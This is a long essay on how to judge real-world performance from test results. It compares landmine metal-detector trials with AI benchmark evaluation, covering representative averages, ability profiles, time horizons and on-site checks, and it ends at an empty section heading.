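Software testers often use combinatorial testing, which covers many combinations of inputs with few tests. Its simplest form includes every pair of input values at least once. This suits conventional software, where a single failure reveals a fault that a programmer can usually find and fix. Wiesbrock argues that trained networks differ because some failures are always to be expected and nobody can correct one by changing a line of code. Testers therefore need to know how often the network fails, and a combinatorial test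 can't measure that if it includes about as many long-snouted cats as short-snouted ones when long-snouted cats are less common in use.

Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tested a network that classifies pictures of pedestrians. Its developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets spread evenly over the combinations of attributes gave clearly different accuracies. Test sets that matched how often each attribute occurs came much closer to the developer's figure, and it hardly mattered whether those frequencies came from the dataset itself or from public statistics and the researchers' own estimates. Modelling the dependencies between attributes as well brought the result closer still.

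This is encouraging for testers who have only rough statistics. But the experiment used test pictures from the network's training data and compared the results with the developer's figure. It supports the claim that independent testers can reproduce a developer's figure, but doesn't show whether that figure would be accurate on a real street.

The objection is also limited to the overall score of a combinatorial test. Such a test may still be the most efficient way to reach rare combinations. Similarly, the metal detector trial at Benkovac was useful more for its results on each soil and target than for its overall score.

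### Two kinds of accuracy

Most AI evaluators have no model of the ODD, only a benchmark whose score they would like to treat as representative of something wider. In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two quantities that a benchmark score may refer to. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Yvinec draws a similar distinction between the share of buried targets found and the probability of detection.

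Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 150 of 200 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 75%, with no uncertainty. If the 200 questions are a random sample of a larger population, its generalized accuracy is probably between about 69% and 81%, because another sample could have been easier or harder. Running the model again on the same questions wouldn't narrow that range. For a model whose answers vary, repeated runs help by reducing the chance variation within each question.

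Benchmark accuracy can show which of two models did better on the questions in the benchmark. A buyer who wants to know which will do better on new questions of the same kind needs generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, reports that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, but not in generalized accuracy. The usual margin of error, calculated from the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also show that statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty can make the accuracy estimates more precise.

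Even generalized accuracy isn't necessarily a representative average for a particular deployer, because it covers questions like those in the benchmark, and a company's customers may ask quite different ones. For example, a score on science questions, even with a narrow margin of error, doesn't show how well a model handles refund requests.

### When the mix changes

A representative average describes the mix of uses at the time of the test, and that mix can change quickly. Anthropic (2026) found that between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on the consumer site for its model Claude, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes this partly to winter holidays and partly to an influx of casual users.

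The effect of a shift in usage on the average depends on how much success rates differ between conditions. If Claude succeeded 20 percentage points more often on personal requests than on coursework, moving 7% of conversations from coursework to personal requests would raise the average by only 1.4 points. For the hypothetical customer-service assistant, an increase in Amharic questions from 10% to 50% lowers the average by 18 points.

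A change in the mix of conditions may also matter less for choosing between systems than for deciding whether one is good enough. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the results of 15 language models on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. One weighting counted every subject equally, another weighted subjects by their number of questions, and a third gave double weight to 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The models' scores changed, but their ranking stayed the same. However, the two best models were about ten points apart under all three weightings, and models with closer scores could more easily change places.

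Users can also change the mix of tasks because the system is good. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude's success rate is lower on tasks that take people longer to do. Users who trust a system with longer tasks may therefore lower its average. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of short tasks and 60% of long ones, and a tenth of its tasks are long. Its average is 91.5%. A new version succeeds on 97% and 75%, and users respond by making half their tasks long. The average falls to 86%, although the new version is better at both kinds of task.

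Users also choose different models for different tasks. Anthropic found that people on its consumer site used Opus, then the strongest class of Claude models, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. If people use Opus for harder tasks, comparing the models' average success in use could understate its ability relative to the others.

The evidence doesn't show that averages generally fall in this way. People who had used Claude for at least six months brought it more demanding tasks, yet their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was still about 4 points after Anthropic controlled for task type, model and country. These users may have learned to ask better questions, or people who got poor results may have left. Another reason for caution is that Claude judged which conversations succeeded. Over the same three months,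 the average request also became slightly simpler as casual users joined. A deployer can't tell in advance which of these effects will be larger, so an average measured before deployment needs checking again as use changes.

### When a rare condition carries most of the harm

If a condition occurs in one task in a thousand, a representative test of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and always failing in that condition lowers a system's average score by only about 0.1 percentage points. If the system also fails on 2% of ordinary tasks, and an error in the rare condition causes a thousand times the loss of an ordinary one, the rare condition accounts for about 98% of the expected loss. A deployer could average losses instead of errors, but would still need to know how often the system fails in that condition. Gans suggests reporting measures such as the result in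 the worst group of tasks alongside the mean when the decision depends mainly on rare failures that cause large losses.

An average can also hide a failure in a common condition. Wiesbrock imagines a railway system that is allowed to miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the risk is 200 times higher for people with dark skin. Wiesbrock concludes that the system must meet the limit for each group. To check this, the tester fixes the skin colour and samples everything else, such as weather and lighting, in its usual proportions for that group. This gives a representative average for each group, so Wiesbrock concedes a good deal to those who want separate results.

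### Reweighting the results

Those who favour separate results can reply that they don't have to choose a mix in advance. If a test has measured each condition, or stratum, an evaluator can multiply each condition's success rate by that condition's share of any mix and add the products. Both testers of the dog and cat classifier would have got 90.7% this way. Wiesbrock recommends the same procedure for existing test results, including those from combinatorial tests.

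*Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) applies this kind of weighting to medical data. Half the cases in its stroke test set are positive, compared with 4.87% in the original dataset. To check whether a model's stated probabilities match what happened, the researchers give each negative case about 20 times the weight of a positive one. They acknowledge that they don't know how common strokes will be where the model is used, and suggest that users substitute the local rate if they know it.

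Reweighting makes the average less precise. The first tester's figure for dogs is based on only 100 pictures, but dogs make up 43% of the real mix. The reweighted average has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 1,000 pictures in the right proportions. A deployer who is sure of the mix and needs only the average does better with a representative test. If the mix is uncertain, the extra pictures of rarer conditions may justify the lower precision.

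The method also requires a measurement in every stratum that matters. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) formally requires the deployment mix to contain only kinds of task that the test could have included. It also assumes that tasks of a given kind produce the same pattern of results in the test and in use. If 20% of a company's questions are in a language nobody tested, and the assistant answers 90% of the others correctly, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, and no choice of weights can narrow that range.

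An evaluator also cannot reweight by a condition that nobody thought to label. A random sample of real cases would still include such conditions about as often as they occur, but before deployment a company may have no real cases to sample.

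## The case for predicting success on each task

To report separate results or a representative average, an evaluator has to list the conditions in advance. The list is short for a metal detector, but a general-purpose AI system may receive a tax question or a chemistry problem, each with its own mix of subject, length and difficulty, and no table can have a row for every mix. A third group of evaluators would therefore describe each task by what it demands and each system by the demands it can meet, and use both descriptions to predict the result.

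Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare predicting an AI system's success on a task to predicting a high jump. A coach who knows that an athlete can clear two metres can predict the result at three metres. Knowing only that the athlete succeeded on 85% of past attempts isn't enough, because that figure leaves out how high the bars were.

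Results for separate conditions have the same weakness. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system scoring 30% in one domain and 80% in another isn't necessarily better at the second, because the tasks there may be easier. Each score also holds only for new tasks with the same mix of difficulty.

### From test items to an ability profile

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) has the most developed version of this approach. It introduces 18 scales, each for one kind of demand that a task makes. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which depends on how long the task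 takes a competent person.

A demand level is a rating of how much of one ability a task requires, from 0 to "5+". In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that each level is a tenfold step up from the one before. Roughly, a task is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would probably include someone who could do it, and at level 4 if that would take 10,000 people. A written guide describes each level and gives three examples. A well-known puzzle that asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has secretly moved it might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for working with numbers.

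OpenAI's model GPT-4o then used the guides to rate 16,108 test items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Each item also received an unguessability score, the chance of getting it wrong by guessing (75% for a question with four options). As a check, five people rated a sample of items and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

Next, the researchers ran a language model on all the items and plotted its success rate against the demand level, one scale at a time. An item that needs level-2 chemistry and level-5 logic is a poor test of a model's chemistry, so each point on a curve includes only items on which no other demand is higher. For knowledge of the natural sciences, this left 3,785 items. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the points and read off the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the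 time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this was 4.3. A model's ability profile is a set of 18 such numbers.

A success curve of this kind closely resembles a POD curve, with demand in place of depth. Neither curve depends on how many hard cases the testers include. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the 3,785 items right. Repeating the level-5 items 500 times would lower this average to below 40% but would not change the curve.

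The resemblance has limits. Mine testers can measure depth with a ruler and keep the mine and soil the same at every depth, but in the AI test the other demands can rise along with the one on the graph. At level 2 for natural sciences, the other demands can be no higher than 2, but at level 4 they can reach 4, so they may cause part of the fall in the curve. The benchmarks also contain few very hard items, so the researchers assume that success drops to zero at level 20 and give this assumed point half the total weight in the fit. Ability estimates above 5, which some models have, depend partly on this assumption.

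A profile can still reveal what a high score hides. Tešić and colleagues estimated the cooperative abilities of AI agents in the Melting Pot contest, in which 23 teams entered agents that had to interact with unfamiliar agents in 51 test scenarios. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. According to the organisers, the winner had used fixed rules written for particular environments. A buyer looking for cooperative agents could have chosen badly by relying on the ranking.

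### How well the predictions worked

A profile can explain a likely failure. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, it will probably fail because its second ability is too low. To predict results, however, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, for each of 15 language models. Each forest takes an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability and returns a probability of success.

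The researchers compared it with two predictors that work from the text of the question. One was a random forest that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model they trained to predict success. They tested all three on new items from familiar tasks, and on whole tasks and whole benchmarks left out of the training.

The table gives two measures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. The first, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The second, in brackets, is the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates.

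| Test | Demand levels | Embeddings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| New tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

A deployer needs both calibration and AUROC. Someone who predicted a model's average accuracy for every item would be well calibrated on familiar tasks, but would have an AUROC of only 0.5 because the predictions wouldn't distinguish the items the model would fail from those it would get right.

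On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand levels ranked items no better than the trained language model did. But its probabilities were more accurate, and it trained in four seconds on a laptop processor, while the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. It was clearly better on new benchmarks, which matter more to a deployer because a company's own tasks are rarely in the test set.

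The predictions can also identify items suitable for a model whose average accuracy is too low. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, got 84% of all items right. On familiar tasks, the predictor gave 55% of the items a success probability above 90%. A company that needed 90% accuracy would have to reject o1 based on its average accuracy, but could use it for those items.

On new benchmarks, the predictions were worst for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest this happened because the test set had too few items hard enough for the strongest models and covered only some of the possible combinations of demands. They expect wider coverage to bring predictions on new benchmarks up to the level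 for familiar tasks, but they haven't yet shown this, so for now deployers of strong reasoning models have the least reason to rely on the method.

### How much the 18 scales add

In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues also test a simpler predictor, trained only on GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. Its AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.84 and 0.75 for the predictor trained on all 18 demand scales. The 18 scales therefore help a lot on familiar tasks but less on new benchmarks. For two of DeepSeek's reasoning models, the simpler predictor ranked items from new benchmarks slightly better than the 18-scale predictor did, although its probabilities were less accurate.

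A predictor with only six of the 19 inputs did almost as well on new benchmarks as one with all of them. Another, using only atypicality, volume and unguessability, had an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks but 0.64 on new benchmarks. Some of the success on familiar tasks thus comes from features such as whether a question is multiple-choice, from which a company may learn little about its own work. Zhou and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers should control these features, but Zhou and colleagues would still keep all the scales because the most useful ones differ between model families.

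The researchers also tried to predict results from the ability profile directly. For each scale, they subtracted the demand from the ability and converted the difference to a number between 0 and 1 with a logistic function. They then combined these numbers using an average that gives extra weight to low values, because a single missing ability can cause a failure. The best version had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11, clearly worse than the random forest on familiar tasks. A deployer who wants the most accurate predictions therefore has to use the random forest, which is harder to interpret than the profile.

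### Why a 50% point is no deployment threshold

A model with an ability of 4 fails half of level-4 tasks. Its success rate on easier tasks depends on how sharply that rate rises as demand falls. Suppose two models both have an ability of 4 for logical reasoning. Each time the demand drops by one level, the first model's odds of success become 20 times greater and the second's three times greater. At level 3, the first succeeds on 95% of tasks and the second on 75%. A company that requires a 95% success rate could use the first model up to level 3, but the second only up to about level 1.3.

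The best-known curve of this kind has only one variable, the length of the task, measured by how long human experts take to do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the curve to calculate a model's "time horizon". The blogger foxphilip describes three steps in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers first record how long human experts take on various tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time. Finally, they find the task length at which the chance equals a chosen threshold, usually 50%.

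In February 2026, METR's longest estimated time horizon was 14 hours 30 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A company that gave the model tasks that take a person that long, almost two working days, should expect it to fail about half of them.

The hypothetical customer-service company needed a success rate above 80%. METR also calculates time horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 1 hour 3 minutes.

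The horizon drops even more steeply at higher success rates. If the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles, the two estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a 95% horizon of about three minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, and the true figure could be quite different, so a deployer who needs 95% success should test many short tasks instead of relying on the tail of a fitted curve.

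The other end of the curve can be uncertain too. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones as models improved. Similarly, if a trial included no deeply buried mines, testers would be unsure where a very good detector begins to fail.

The ADeLe Team, which created the 18 scales and the rated test set ADeLe, compares the time horizon to its volume scale. In a 2026 post, the team argues that any single dimension has limited power to predict results. The weaker performance of the single difficulty rating supports this, at least on familiar tasks. Two programming tasks may each take an expert two hours, one because it requires obscure knowledge and the other because it requires careful logic. A curve based on time alone gives a model the same chance of success on both,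 much as a POD curve for several soils combined gives the same figure for clay and bauxite.

### Matching profiles to workplace tasks

The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version, and invites others to help build new versions. In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues applied a related method to six models from Google and OpenAI, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to help organisations decide which tasks to give to AI.

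The researchers wrote 18 scales of their own for basic abilities, such as working memory, planning and keeping track of objects that are out of sight, which an employer can take for granted in adult workers but not in AI systems. Two AI models rated about 19,500 benchmark items. Many demands tended to occur together, which made it hard to estimate the abilities separately, so the researchers merged the scales into eight.

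All six models had similarly shaped profiles, with strengths in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weaknesses in planning and in reasoning about objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest abilities overall, and its largest lead was in planning.

The researchers used questionnaires from 410 employees in six fields to find out what jobs require. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each one, designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities the helper would need most. A model's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities, weighted by these points.

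Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. Employees gave the most weight to nearly the same abilities for every activity, so matching models to activities hardly changed the ranking. A company choosing a single model would have learned almost as much from each model's average ability. The scores may be more useful for choosing tasks. At one company, communicating and researching looked the most promising, while many of the models still fell short on problem solving and computer use, which were also important activities.

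These scores are not probabilities of success, because the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it a task demanded. Explaining a refund policy and calming a furious customer may both depend mainly on language and social understanding, but calming the customer is much harder. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores only to choose which tasks to try in a pilot. They would prefer to rate the demands of workplace tasks directly, but suitable collections of example tasks don't exist for most jobs.

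They also admit that the profiles describe base models alone, while companies increasingly deploy agents with external memory, planning modules and tools. For example, a tool that tracks what is happening in the background can make up for a model's weakness with things out of sight. A company relying on the base model's profile might then rule out a task that the agent could do.

The researchers also haven't compared the suitability scores with results at work. They tested the profiling method on 20 simulated agents whose abilities they knew, and it recovered those abilities well. But these agents combined their abilities by the rule the method assumes, and real models may not. People and AI systems may also use different abilities for the same task. Programmers depend heavily on planning, for instance, while an AI system may succeed by recognising familiar patterns in code.

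### Where predictions can go wrong

Every prediction from demand levels depends on the ratings, and AI raters don't always agree. Prunty and colleagues dropped two of their 18 scales because GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no agreement on them. On the scales they kept, the two models' ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. But for the hypothetical model with the steep curve, rating a level-4 task just one level lower would raise the predicted success rate from 50% to 95%.

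Zhou and colleagues reply that their results don't depend on one rater. The predictions were about as good when they replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, and moderately worse with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They also checked whether GPT-4o tended to fail the questions on which its ratings differed from people's. The correlation averaged close to zero across the scales, though on individual scales it ranged from −0.35 to 0.38.

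They add that rating errors make the method look worse than it is, so better raters should improve its predictions. This is plausible, since the weakest rater also gave the weakest predictions. The argument is less reassuring for a company that has to rate its own unusual tasks now and has no human consensus to check its ratings against.

Some failures have little to do with the rated demands. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording the instructions for GAIA tasks markedly reduced several models' accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two similar wordings would normally get the same ratings. Models can also give different answers to the same question, or succeed because they have memorised the answer. The researchers think developers should address much of this by making their systems more predictable.

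A predictor can allow for failures that occur at random. If a model fails on one in five tasks of a certain kind for no visible reason, a predicted success rate of 80% is still correct for a large batch of them, but it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to check.

More serious errors can arise when failures follow a pattern that the ratings don't capture. None of the 18 scales measures a question's language. Suppose the hypothetical customer-service assistant's English and Amharic questions have the same demand levels. A predictor trained on the original benchmark would give every question a 90.5% chance of success, the assistant's overall score. It would be perfectly calibrated over the whole test but would overstate the 50% success rate in Amharic by about 40 percentage points.

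Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add more scales, and the company could add language as an input. The predictor could then learn the difference if someone had suspected it and tested enough questions in Amharic.

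## The case for checking performance at the place of use

A prediction can fail when a deployer's tasks differ from the tested ones in a way that nobody rated. Separate results and representative averages have the same weakness, because they also come from tests in other places. On a fourth view, results from elsewhere are a guide at most, and a deployer should rely on checking the system where it will be used.

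Roger Hess, a demining consultant who had used metal detectors for over 20 years, writes in the introduction to the handbook by Guelle and colleagues that it is essential for users to know the depth their detector actually reaches at the task site. He writes that accidents had happened over the previous ten years because deminers and their supervisors did not understand the limits of their detectors. Manufacturers usually tried to help, but they rarely knew the conditions in which deminers would use the equipment. The depth a detector reaches depends on the target, but deminers can usually predict the smallest target in an area, so they know what to test with.

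Gaal attributes most demining accidents to deminers breaking the prescribed procedures rather than to detectors failing. Hess doesn't claim that misunderstood detectors cause most accidents, so both may be right. In that case, a depth check would prevent only some of the injuries to deminers. The check also protects the people who later use the land, because a mine too deep for the detector stays in the ground after the team leaves.

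### Measuring detection depth on site

CEN's 2008 guideline on soils describes two ways for deminers to measure this depth. In the first, they bury targets at fixed depths, mark the positions on the surface and see which ones the detector finds. In the second, which needs no digging, the operator sets the detector to the highest sensitivity at which it stays silent over the local soil. If no setting keeps it silent, the operator stops the test, because the detector can't compensate for that soil.

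The operator then sweeps the search head at its normal height above the ground, with a target fixed in the air above the head. The target counts as detected if the alarm sounds on at least five sweeps in a row. The operator raises the target by no more than 1 cm at a time until the detector stops finding it, and uses the last successful height to calculate an equivalent depth:

depth = TH − 2 × SH − W

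TH is the target's height above the soil, SH is the height of the sweep, and W is the thickness of the search head. The distance between the head and the target is TH − SH − W. When a mine is underground, SH of that distance is air between the head and the soil, so SH must be subtracted again to get the equivalent depth. If the head is 2 cm thick, sweeps 3 cm above the ground and detects the target up to a height of 18 cm, the equivalent depth is 10 cm.

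The calculation assumes that a detector responds to a target in the air as it would to one buried at the same distance. CEN expects this to hold for most soils and detectors, and provides a test for teams that want to confirm it.

The result is a best case, like Gaal's detection heights. In 2005, the four detectors' average heights for PMA-2 mines in Obrovac soil ranged from 7.4 to 10.0 cm. Even the best detector would therefore miss about half of the PMA-2 mines at 10 cm if the operator knew where to look, and more in a blind search. A team should treat its own on-site figure as an upper limit and leave a margin below it.

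One measurement is also not enough. Gaal recommends using several operators and repeating the set-up, since a single unlucky set-up would bias every reading that followed. Even within one series, detectors sometimes gave odd results, such as finding targets at 6, 7, 8 and 10 cm but not at 9 cm.

### Soil measurements in place of a trial

No team can repeat a depth test on every patch of ground, so CEN also describes quick measurements of the soil. The most useful is the ground reference height. The team adjusts a metal detector until it just responds to a 1 cm steel ball held 14 cm away in air, then lowers it towards the ground. The height at which it sounds shows how strongly the soil disturbs the detector. For one model, the Schiebel AN19, CEN classes a soil as neutral if the height is below 1 cm and very severe if above 20 cm.

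The reference height depends on the detector, so teams can compare sites only if they always use the same model. CEN prefers a model without ground compensation for this purpose, because compensation would hide much of the soil's signal. The team's clearance detector may well have compensation and cope much better with the same ground. An organisation that has done depth tests in several soils can make its own table linking the reference height to the depth its detectors reach.

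A simpler test uses a magnet. A deminer dries some soil, grinds it finely, spreads it on paper and moves the magnet underneath. If grains move, the soil is highly magnetic and will probably interfere with a detector, but soil that passes this test may still interfere, especially with pulse detectors. Colour is a poor guide too, since magnetic soils are often reddish but many reddish soils aren't magnetic. Salty soils can disturb a detector when wet but usually not when dry, so a check in the dry season could mislead a team that works after rain.

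CEN acknowledged in 2008 that nobody could yet link these soil properties accurately to a detector's performance. Takahashi and colleagues later ranked four soils, and their ranking matched the average trial results, which is encouraging. But a ranking can only show a team that its soil is harder for a detector than the soil in a trial, not how many centimetres of detection depth the detector will lose.

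Soil measurements are most useful for deciding when to repeat a depth test. CEN lists visible signs that the soil has changed, such as a different colour, texture, vegetation or amount of stone, and adds that soil tends to vary more down a slope than across it.

An AI deployer can make a similar comparison with little effort by checking how its own inputs differ from a benchmark's in language, length and subject. A large difference is a good reason to test again, although it doesn't show how far the success rate will fall.

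### Why trials and minefields give different results

The low detection rates in the German trial at Oberjettenberg in May 2003 surprised many experts. Gaal blames the difficult depths, the short training, the absence of danger and the constant switching between detectors, which left operators little time to adjust. Operators marked so imprecisely that they missed some shallow mines containing a lot of metal. Gaal argues that if detectors performed this badly in minefields, there would be many more accidents. The argument is indirect, because a missed mine doesn't necessarily injure anyone during clearance, but it makes such a high miss rate in real minefields hard to believe.

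A second trial at Oberjettenberg in November 2003 gives more direct evidence. The operators were again German soldiers with no demining experience, and four of the lanes still held most of their original targets. The soldiers trained for a full day on each detector model, twice as long as before. They did six runs a day, down from an average of eight, and used only two or three models each week. On the targets and detectors common to both trials, the probability of detection rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and the false alarm rate did not change.

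The share of missed targets fell from 16% to 10%, more than a third. The 95% confidence intervals were about 0.03 wide, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the organisers changed the training and the workload together, so the trial can't show which mattered more.

In the 2005 trial at Benkovac, four experienced deminers wore their protective equipment and did at most two runs a day. After every run, a section leader searched about 3 m of each lane again and could order the deminer to repeat the work. Gaal compared the results for two detectors with those from 2003, using the same type of mine, depths and soils. One detector's probability of detection rose, and the other's false alarm rate fell. Gaal attributes these improvements entirely to the human factor.

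A clearance team could therefore match its soil, mines and depths to those of a trial and still get a different POD. AI systems that people work with have the same problem. The engineers who test a customer-service assistant may write clear, complete questions, while real customers leave out their order number and ask about two things at once. If staff review the answers, the result also depends on how carefully they read them. A local check should include real customers' questions and the staff who review the answers.

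### The misreading of the 2007 report

The low scores in *South-East Europe Interim Report Field Trial Croatia* (Guelle, Gaal and colleagues, 2007) surprised the mine-clearance community. The report describes a trial at Benkovac in September and October 2006, in which testers compared commercial detectors in different soils. Yvinec explains that readers mistook rates measured at deliberately extreme depths for field performance.

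The report made this mistake easy. Its introduction describes the programme's field trials as taking place "under realistic conditions", and gives its purpose as assessing detectors suitable for South-East Europe. The soils and types of mine came from the region, but the depths were unrealistic, and a reader who looked only at the overall rates would not have seen them.

To estimate field performance from such a trial, a team needs the probability of detection (POD) at each depth and some idea of how deep the local mines lie. The detection rates near the surface usually matter most.

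Readers of AI benchmarks can mistake a test score for performance in the field. Designers may choose very hard questions to tell strong models apart, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that a model would fail 60% of ordinary office tasks. A buyer who assumes it does may reject a good system. It is more dangerous to assume that a model will do as well in the field as it did under easy or familiar conditions.

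### AI mine detection on new ground

Researchers have trained image-recognition systems to find mines in drone photographs. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?* (July 2024), Gasser, a consultant who had studied earlier failures of demining technology, wrote that such a system could achieve a detection rate above 95% for a few types of mine lying in plain view. Gasser warned that it would be far harder to detect buried and unfamiliar mines almost perfectly against varied backgrounds, and feared that developers would test their systems in only one or two carefully prepared trials.

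More recent results suggest that even mines on the surface can be hard to detect in a new place. Karwandyar and colleagues at Binghamton University (2026) trained several versions of a model to detect the PFM-1, a plastic mine about the size of a mobile phone that armed forces scatter over wide areas. They measured precision, the share of the model's alarms that were mines, and recall, the share of mines the model found. Recall corresponds to the share of targets found in a metal detector trial.

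Precision was 78–91% and recall was 76–88% on validation images, which resembled the training images. The researchers then collected separate images of an inert PFM-1 and of 3D-printed replicas painted to match. Precision on these was 74–80%, but recall was only 14–24%. An operator who checked only the alarms would have noticed little wrong, since about three in four were still correct, but the model would have missed at least three-quarters of the mines.

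Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*, reports that recall fell from 93% on familiar images to 24% on new ones for a model trained only on images of PFM-1 mines, and from 85% to 14% for a version that had also learned to recognise everyday objects. The figures for new images match those of Karwandyar and colleagues, but the figures for familiar images don't, perhaps because the researchers used more than one set. Both accounts show a very large drop. Thomas Pingel, one of the researchers, told Rock-Torcivia that scores of 80 or 90% are easy to get without separately collected test data.

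Low recall matters less for the job the researchers have in mind. According to Binghamton University (2026), they want a first survey that shows whether an area may be dangerous, before deminers search it properly. If a field contains 20 mines and the model has a 14% chance of finding each one independently, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the misses may not be independent. If long grass hides one mine from the model, it probably hides the others too, and the survey could miss every mine in the field. A team needs to know the model's recall in its own vegetation before it can treat a lack of alarms as evidence that a field is safe.

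Even the separate images don't fully represent a minefield. According to the university, the mines were in its own nature preserve. They are inert and carry a Cyrillic letter that marks them as training devices, which live mines don't have. The researchers suspect that this letter may have affected what the model learned.

*SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested many more models for a change of place, comparing 35 versions of detection models on images of imitation PFM-1 and PMA-2 mines lying on the surface. The familiar images came from Italy. The new ones came from the United States and had different slopes, camera angles and distances. The main score, mAP@50, combines precision and recall across alarm thresholds and averages over the types of mine. A detection counts if the model's box overlaps the true box enough, a rule similar in role to the halo in a metal detector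 trial.

The best model on the Italian images scored 0.908, but a different model did best on the American images, with a score of 0.799 and a recall of 0.675. A buyer who chose the model that did best on familiar data would not have got the best one for the new place, and even the best model there missed about a third of the mines. Lekhak and colleagues also cite an earlier system for finding PFM-1 mines, whose accuracy fell from 99.3% to 71.5% when its developers tested it on completely withheld data.

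These falls vary considerably in size, so a deployer can't simply subtract a standard amount from a published score. Part of an apparent fall may also come from errors in the test. In the original version of the dataset used by Lekhak and colleagues, the labels for the two types of mine were swapped in the American images. Correcting them raised one family of models' average score on those images by about 25 percentage points. Someone who tested those models with the original labels would have wrongly attributed the effect of the label errors to the new location.

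Physical checks can go wrong in a similar way. Ground-penetrating radar responds to disturbed earth, so a team that has just buried a target may detect the digging instead of the mine. CEN therefore suggests digging a second hole, filling it in without a target, and waiting until the radar no longer reacts to it. An AI deployer can take the equivalent precaution by having a second person check the answer key before the test.

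### Medical AI and other systems in new places

Rock-Torcivia reports similar problems outside mine detection. A 2018 study by Caltech researchers tested systems that recognise animals in photos taken by automatic cameras at 20 locations. The systems did extremely well at the locations used in training but poorly at new ones.

In medical imaging, a 2019 review found that only 6% of publications on AI included a test on data from outside the original source. Another review, of 86 deep-learning systems for radiology, found that 81% were less accurate on outside data. The second figure doesn't show how much accuracy fell, and about one system in five lost none. Still, it gives hospitals a strong reason not to assume that a developer's accuracy figure will apply to their own patients.

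A successful test at one outside hospital doesn't show that the system will work at the next, which may have different scanners and patients. A hospital could first run the system on its own past scans, whose diagnoses it already knows, and then on new scans without showing the results to doctors. Neither step would affect a patient's treatment. The hospital would have to repeat the check after buying a new scanner or installing a new version of the software, as deminers repeat a depth test when the soil changes.

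If doctors missed a cancer in a past scan and nobody found it later, the hospital's records will list the scan as healthy, and a system that spots the cancer will appear to have raised a false alarm. The hospital may need specialists to review the cases where the system and the records disagree before it trusts the result.

### Tests that people and models can recognise

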